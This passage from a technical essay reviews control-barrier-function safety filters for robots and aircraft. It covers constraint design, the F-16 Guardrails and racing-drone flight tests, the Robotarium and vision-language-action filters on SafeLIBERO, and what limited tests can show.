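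The second system is a cart carrying a pole that must not lean more than 60 degrees. In one version, the machine can push the cart and twist the pole. The nominal controller used only the torque on the pole to bring it to 55 degrees, and the pole swung past the limit on the way. The filter kept the pole within its limit by also pushing the cart, but nothing then removed the cart's momentum, so the cart rolled away. A second constraint, which required a measure of the cart's position and speed to shrink, kept the cart in place, and the pole still reached 55 degrees.

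For some constraints, no choice of upstream controller can keep every trajectory bounded. For every linear system with fewer inputs than states, *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* constructs a safe set with a flat boundary in which some trajectories run off to infinity under every controller that obeys the constraint. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions for telling in advance whether a linear system with a flat boundary will have undesired equilibria, run off to infinity, or reach its goal from every starting point.

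### Harms that h leaves out

A filter that only measures the angle of the pole will not stop the cart from hitting someone. The same is true of any harm that does not appear in h. Existing filters mostly handle geometric constraints such as collisions, as Brunke and colleagues note, so engineers usually write h in terms of distances. But a robot arm can also do a lot of damage without touching anything it should avoid, and an h based only on distances does not cover that.

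Suppose a robot arm is holding a glass a metre above the floor, and h is the distance between the arm and the nearest obstacle. The upstream controller commands the gripper to open. Opening it has almost no effect on h, so the corresponding entry of L_g h is practically zero and the filter passes the command. The glass falls and breaks, but h stays positive. A command to switch on a heating element would pass for the same reason, even if the arm were holding the element next to a curtain.

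When the arm accelerates a cup of water sideways, the water's surface tilts with a slope equal to the acceleration divided by gravity. If the cup has a radius of 4 cm and the water is 1 cm below the rim, it spills at about 2.5 m/s², even without sloshing. An upstream controller that starts and stops the arm at 5 m/s² will therefore spill the water even when the arm is far from any obstacle.

Adding a harm to the constraints extends the guarantee to that harm for every upstream controller. Without the constraint, preventing the harm depends entirely on the upstream controller, and the filter was supposed to remove that dependence. Constraints can also cover more than collisions. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), which uses reachability instead of CBFs, includes a simulated task in which an arm has to stack coloured blocks in an order given in words. The nominal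 controller ignores the order. The filter expresses the rule through the gripper's distance from the blocks, because the rule concerns which block the gripper approaches.

### What another constraint costs

Each added constraint removes inputs from K(x) and can conflict with the others. If the arm's motors can brake at 10 m/s², an arm moving at 1 m/s can stop within 5 cm. With the full cup, it can brake at only 2.5 m/s² without spilling, so it needs 20 cm. At 1 m/s and 10 cm from an obstacle, it can avoid a collision or a spill, but not both. To guarantee both, the designer has to use the longer stopping distance in h, which lowers the permitted speed from 1.4 to 0.7 m/s when the arm is 10 cm from an obstacle.

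The designer could instead keep the collision constraint strict and relax the spill constraint with a slack variable, since a spill is less harmful than an injury. As with any slack variable, the designer then needs to clamp the commands to limit how far the upstream controller can exceed the spill limit.

Combining constraints to save computing time also costs space. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* merges the functions h₁ to h_M of its obstacles into one:

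h = −(1/β) log(e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βh_M))

The merged function is never larger than the smallest of the individual functions, so its safe set lies inside the original one. For M functions, the merged value can be lower than the smallest by up to log(M)/β. With β = 5, as in the five-obstacle experiment, merging lowers h by about 0.14 where two constraints have the same value and the others are far away. A gap between two obstacles therefore closes if neither function exceeds 0.14 anywhere along it. A larger β lowers h less but makes it bend more sharply near corners.

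The filter also has to measure whatever a new constraint depends on. It cannot apply the limit for a full cup unless a sensor or an upstream program, such as a language model that labels objects, determines that the cup is full. Some harms do not affect the quantities a motion controller normally measures. A hospital robot bringing a patient someone else's medicine may follow the same corridor at the same speed, with the same values of h, as one bringing the right medicine. A filter could distinguish the two only if its state included the label on the box and the patient's name.

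## Tests with pilots and learned policies giving the commands

Experiments can show whether a real machine satisfies the assumptions of the invariance theorem, though they cannot refute the theorem itself. The most useful experiments use commands that the filter's designers did not choose. In published tests, the commands have come from pilots instructed to break the limits, strangers who uploaded their own programs, and neural networks given no information about the filter. None of these commands could have caused a violation if every assumption had held.

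### Pilots who tried to break the limits

Between 9 and 20 September 2024, pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California flew a modified F-16, the X-62 VISTA, with a safety filter called Guardrails. They covered 14 test points in five flights. Singletary and colleagues published the results in March 2026 and believe these were the first flights of a CBF-based filter on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

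The filter adjusted two commands, the roll rate and the load factor (the g-force on the pilot), without solving a quadratic program. It enforced the altitude limits and a geofence (a virtual boundary around restricted airspace) by blending the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It enforced the load limits by clamping the command.

In the altitude test, the floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling was 22,700 feet. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet, tried to climb through the ceiling and then tried to dive through the floor. The jet stayed within these limits, and the pilot always kept some control. But the filter began to intervene well above the floor, and the jet bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against the limit. The theorem only guarantees that the aircraft stays in the set, so it doesn't rule out either effect.

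In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the fence, and the filter banked the jet until it was flying parallel to it. The pilot then commanded hard rolls towards the restricted airspace for about 25 seconds, but the filter passed on only small roll rates and the jet stayed out. In later tests, the pilots tried to breach the fence and the altitude floor together, in one case repeatedly over ten minutes, but the jet never crossed either limit.

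In one of these combined tests, the constraints nearly conflicted. The filter banked the jet to 75 degrees to keep it outside the fence. The load factor in a level turn is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, so holding altitude at 75 degrees takes about 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit. At 76 degrees, holding altitude would have exceeded that limit.

The load factor was the one quantity that did exceed its limits, which were 0.2 and 4 g. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick and requested far more than 4 g, the filter cut the command to 4 g, but the measured load still overshot by a fraction of a g. In the filter's model this cannot happen. The model assumes that the actual load factor N follows the commanded one, u, with a simple lag:

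N' = (u − N)/τ

where τ is a time constant. At N = 4 the rate is (u − 4)/τ, which no clamped command can make positive.

The real jet responds in a more complicated way and can overshoot the command before settling. Suppose it overshoots every sudden change by 16%, as a moderately damped system does. A jump in the command from 1 g to 4 g then produces a peak of about 4.5 g, while a pilot who pulls gradually barely exceeds 4 g. The violation therefore depends on the pilot, even though the clamp is the same. Singletary and colleagues suggest clamping to a narrower range or using a more detailed actuator model.

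The team counts all 14 test points as successes, which is fair for altitude and geofence but generous for the load factor. (Singletary is also the chief executive of 3Laws, a company that develops such safety technology.) The altitude and geofence results are better than the theorem alone could guarantee. The model treats the jet as a point mass in still air and leaves out changes in airspeed, yet in some tests the jet lost speed rapidly. The team also tuned the backup turn using simulations and pilots' comments rather than proving it valid, as the theorem requires. The filter evidently had enough margin to tolerate these errors, but the flights do not show how much more error it could have tolerated.

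A computer can also fly the VISTA, but a human flew all of these tests. The theorem applies in either case, but the overshoot might differ because a program can change its commands faster than a pilot can move the stick.

### A racing drone at 104 km/h

The blended filter had first worked on a much smaller aircraft, a racing drone that Singletary and colleagues tested in 2022. The drone's 10-gram computer evaluated the filter in 0.35 milliseconds and ran it 400 times per second. The pilot, who wore video goggles, flew at up to 104 km/h towards a virtual barrier 40 m from the start. The filter began braking 15 m before the barrier and stopped the drone 1.7 m short of it, although the pilot kept pushing forward. Stopping in that distance required an average deceleration of more than 3 g, so the drone tilted by nearly 90 degrees.

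In a second test, the pilot sent no commands, to simulate a lost radio link, and the drone fell from 70 m. The barrier was half a metre above the ground. The drone reached 60 km/h before the filter stopped it 1.8 m above the ground. In each of four further flights, the pilot flew the drone at a barrier two to four times. Singletary and colleagues report no overshoot in any of these flights.

These results agree with the theorem, whose assumptions the drone probably satisfied better than the F-16 did. The drone's flight controller tracked the commanded rotation very accurately, and the filter's model included the small remaining delay. At top speed the drone covered about 7 cm between updates, which is little compared with 1.7 m. The accuracy of its position estimate is less certain, because if the published distances come from the same satellite and inertial unit that supplied the filter,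 an error in that unit would not appear in them.

### Strangers' programs on shared robots

The pilots in these tests were working with the filter's designers. A CBF filter at the Robotarium, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has received commands from a far wider range of upstream controllers, because anyone can apply to run a program on the lab's small two-wheeled robots over the internet for free. Pickem, Wang and colleagues (2016) argue in *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* that such a facility has to protect its hardware without overly restricting which programs people can run.

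*The Robotarium* (2016) describes a filter that keeps users' commands inside K(x), with constraints for every pair of robots and for the edges of the workspace. The filter changes a command only when a collision is imminent, and the paper describes the resulting operation as provably collision-free.

According to *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt, 2019), hundreds of people had run thousands of experiments on the testbed by 2019. Many had written no collision avoidance of their own, some because they were not roboticists and others because they were studying higher-level questions, so they relied on the filter to prevent collisions. Robots still collided at times, and a human operator had to mark the affected experiments for a rerun.

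Emam and colleagues attribute the collisions to wheel slip and lost data packets. The original proof excludes both disturbances, so the collisions do not contradict it. Their remedy is to add a margin to the barrier condition. They assume that each wheel may turn up to 5 radians per second (a fifth of its top speed) faster or slower than commanded. Because these errors affect h' linearly, the worst case is always one of the four combinations of extreme errors, so the computer only has to check those four.

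To test the margin, the researchers arranged 22 robots in a circle and commanded each one to drive to the opposite side, so all their paths crossed in the middle. They repeated this for an extended period with and without the margin. Without it, at least two robots were closer together than the permitted 12 cm for a total of 138 seconds. Adding the margin reduced that time to zero and raised the average time to solve the quadratic program only from 4.0 to 4.5 milliseconds.

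This is strong evidence that disturbances caused the violations, because nothing else changed. It is weaker evidence about users' programs, because the commands came from the researchers' own simple controller. Their formula also assumes the same wheel error for both robots in a pair, although one robot's wheels can slip while the other's do not. Under this assumption, the error's effects on the two robots cancel for some combinations of headings and leave no margin.

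### A filter behind a vision-language-action policy

Learned policies for robot arms add a difficulty because the system has to detect obstacles on a cluttered table from camera images, whereas the Robotarium's designers know the shape of every robot.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) placed a CBF filter called AEGIS after π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action policy. A vision-language model reads the instruction and the camera image and names the one object most likely to be in the way. Other software locates this object in three dimensions and encloses it in an ellipsoid. The filter keeps that ellipsoid apart from a second one around the gripper.

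SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark built for the tests, has 16 tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target and another with an obstacle in the arm's path. Each version has 50 random arrangements, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

When the π0.5 policy could move the gripper but not rotate it, the AEGIS filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9%. Another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, avoided collisions in 15.1% of episodes without a filter. When π0.5 could also rotate the gripper, AEGIS raised its collision-free share from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 50.9% to 68.1% without rotation and from 57.8% to 67.5% with it, partly because an obstacle that the arm knocks over can hide the target.

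In the longest tasks with rotation, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as high above the table, where the policy may behave erratically and fail to bring the arm back.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never touch the obstacle if the software identifies the right object and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. Collisions still occurred in 22% and 31% of the filtered episodes. Hu and colleagues give two causes. The software sometimes violated the proof's assumptions by picking the wrong obstacle, putting it in the wrong place or underestimating its size, and the filter does not protect the arm above the gripper. They do not say how many collisions each cause produced.

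The software is likely to underestimate an obstacle's size because it discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre to remove stray measurements. If the obstacle is a thin rod 20 cm long and the points are spread evenly along it, this cuts 2 cm off each end. The theorem requires the ellipsoid to enclose the whole rod, but after this cut it may not.

Sampling is a less likely cause. AEGIS uses α(h) = 10h and updates its commands every 0.05 seconds, so the gain times the period is 0.5, the same as in the safe version of the wall example. The function h measures distance to a plane between the gripper and the obstacle. If the plane stays fixed and the gripper does not rotate, h changes at a constant rate while the command is held. In this simplified model, holding the command cannot by itself cause a collision, but the model leaves out the lag between a real arm's motion and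 its commands.

Hu and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm, using two tasks with two obstacle arrangements each. The unfiltered policy hit the obstacles, and the filtered one avoided them. They did not publish the number of trials, so the tests show that the method can work on hardware, but not how reliably.

### Obstacles that move

Vision-language models are too slow to run at every control step, so safety filters that rely on them usually identify obstacles only once, at the start. *Your Model Already Knows* (June 2026) proposes a faster method and tests it on SafeLIBERO with an added level in which an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds during the episode.

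The method uses the policy's attention, the internal weights that set how much each part of an image affects the network's output. The researchers found one component of π0.5 whose attention reliably falls on the object the arm is about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, treats that object as the target and everything else as an obstacle, and updates all positions at every step. They compared it with a filter that receives one obstacle's exact initial position from the simulator but never updates it. The table averages the results over the benchmark's four groups of tasks, with 200 episodes per group at each level.

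| Obstacle | Filter | Collisions (%) | Task success (%) | Success without collision (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, near the target | None | 87.6 | 55.0 | 11.5 |
| | Initial position only | 17.8 | 73.0 | 63.1 |
| | KNOWS | 23.6 | 67.5 | 59.9 |
| Fixed, in the arm's path | None | 77.0 | 57.8 | 20.0 |
| | Initial position only | 23.9 | 67.8 | 55.6 |
| | KNOWS | 31.3 | 71.1 | 53.8 |
| Moving | None | 76.3 | 69.4 | 21.4 |
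| | Initial position only | 70.8 | 63.5 | 25.5 |
| | KNOWS | 26.9 | 69.1 | 55.8 |

When the obstacle moved, the filter that relied on the obstacle's initial position was almost useless, because it kept enforcing its barrier condition around a place where the obstacle no longer was. The theory predicts this result when a measurement is outdated.

KNOWS still had collisions in more than a quarter of the episodes with moving obstacles. Its constraint omits the obstacle's own motion, which a correct barrier condition would include, but this is probably not the main cause, because the collision rate was about the same with fixed obstacles. The researchers point to other faults: the filter protects only the gripper, the ellipsoids can be too small, the tracker can confuse objects, and a lower-level controller follows the filtered command imperfectly. Agarwal's filter also covered the wrist and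 forearm but still let some collisions through.

The researchers describe their h as a practical safety margin rather than a formal certificate. This slightly understates h itself, since a nonnegative value does imply that a plane fits between the two ellipsoids. The weakness is in the update, where the quadratic program predicts the next value of h with a linear approximation. When the plane's direction changes, the true value can be lower than predicted. The theorem would therefore not guarantee zero collisions for this filter, even with perfect perception.

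Timing would also be a concern on a real robot, because a moving arm can't wait for a late result as a simulator can. The filter and its perception software take 49.3 milliseconds per step on average, and the control period is 50 milliseconds, so a step only slightly slower than average would miss its deadline.

### When the policy's attention selects the constraints

KNOWS gives the upstream controller a second way to affect the filter. The policy supplies the nominal command, and its attention also determines which object the filter leaves out of the constraints. If the task is to pick up a cup but the attention falls on a vase, the filter stops treating the vase as an obstacle, and the quadratic program can no longer protect it.

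If no object clearly receives the most attention, the filter treats the whole scene as obstacles. If its optimization problem has no solution, the filter stops the arm instead of passing on the policy's command. Both rules are sensible, but neither helps when the attention falls clearly on the wrong object.

Their own data suggest that this matters. In 80 episodes of long tasks, they recorded the policy's attention without using it for control. In a random pair of one successful and one failed episode, the successful one had higher early attention to the correct target about 89% of the time. The researchers see this as a useful warning signal. It also implies that the filter's choice of obstacles is likely to be least reliable when the policy is confused, which is when an independent filter would be most valuable. The researchers expect a weaker policy to produce less useful attention, so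 replacing the policy could weaken the filter even if the filter's code stayed the same.

### What surveys report about language models in control

Experiments with text-only language models are harder to compare because the models are used in so many roles. In their 2026 survey, Du and Chan find that more capable models often have weaker formal assurances, and they call the widespread lack of stability proofs the field's central open problem.

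Du and Chan treat a hallucination as a random error in the settings that the language model gives to a faster controller, and they assume a limit on how often large errors occur. If the controller tolerates small disturbances, the whole system should remain approximately stable. They call this a design template rather than a theorem, because users have to justify the assumptions for each application.

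A CBF filter does not need a limit on errors that reach it only through the nominal command, u_nom. If a language model can also change the constraints, its errors in doing so would need a limit. It is hard to see how an engineer would establish that limit for a commercial model that its provider updates without notice.

In *Physical AI*, a broader survey of robots with learned components, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence about how a system behaves from mechanisms that constrain its behaviour. They give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp unsuitable or the movement late, and one needs evidence from each component to tell which. The same applies to the remaining collisions on SafeLIBERO, because an engineer cannot tell from the collision rate alone whether to buy a better camera or rewrite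 the filter.

### How much a limited number of tests can show

A single violation shows that some assumption is false for the machine being tested, but tests without violations are much weaker evidence that the assumptions hold. If the F-16's 14 test points had been independent random samples of what pilots do, 14 successes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure probability was below about 19%.

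The test points were not random, and deliberate attacks are more informative than ordinary flying. But the most dangerous command is not always the obvious one. In the wall example, it was constant full speed. With the 16% overshoot assumed for the jet's load factor, a sudden pull from 1 g to the 4 g limit peaks at about 4.5 g. Alternating between the lowest and highest permitted commands, in time with the jet's own oscillation, could reach about 4.7 g. A pilot is unlikely to find that timing by accident, but a learned policy might, and a program that searched for it certainly could.

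The 1,600 episodes in the robot-arm benchmark cover many arrangements of objects, but AEGIS and KNOWS both filtered the same policy, π0.5. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether either filter would work equally well with another policy. A more direct test of independence from the upstream controller would run one unchanged filter with several unrelated policies, and with a program that searches for the commands that lower h the most.

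More tests would still leave most possible commands untried, so the claim about every upstream controller has to come from the proof. Engineers can often test the proof's assumptions more efficiently than its conclusion. For the F-16's load limit, they would learn more about whether the limit will hold for the next pilot from measuring how far the jet overshoots a series of sudden commands than from another 14 attempts to break the limit.
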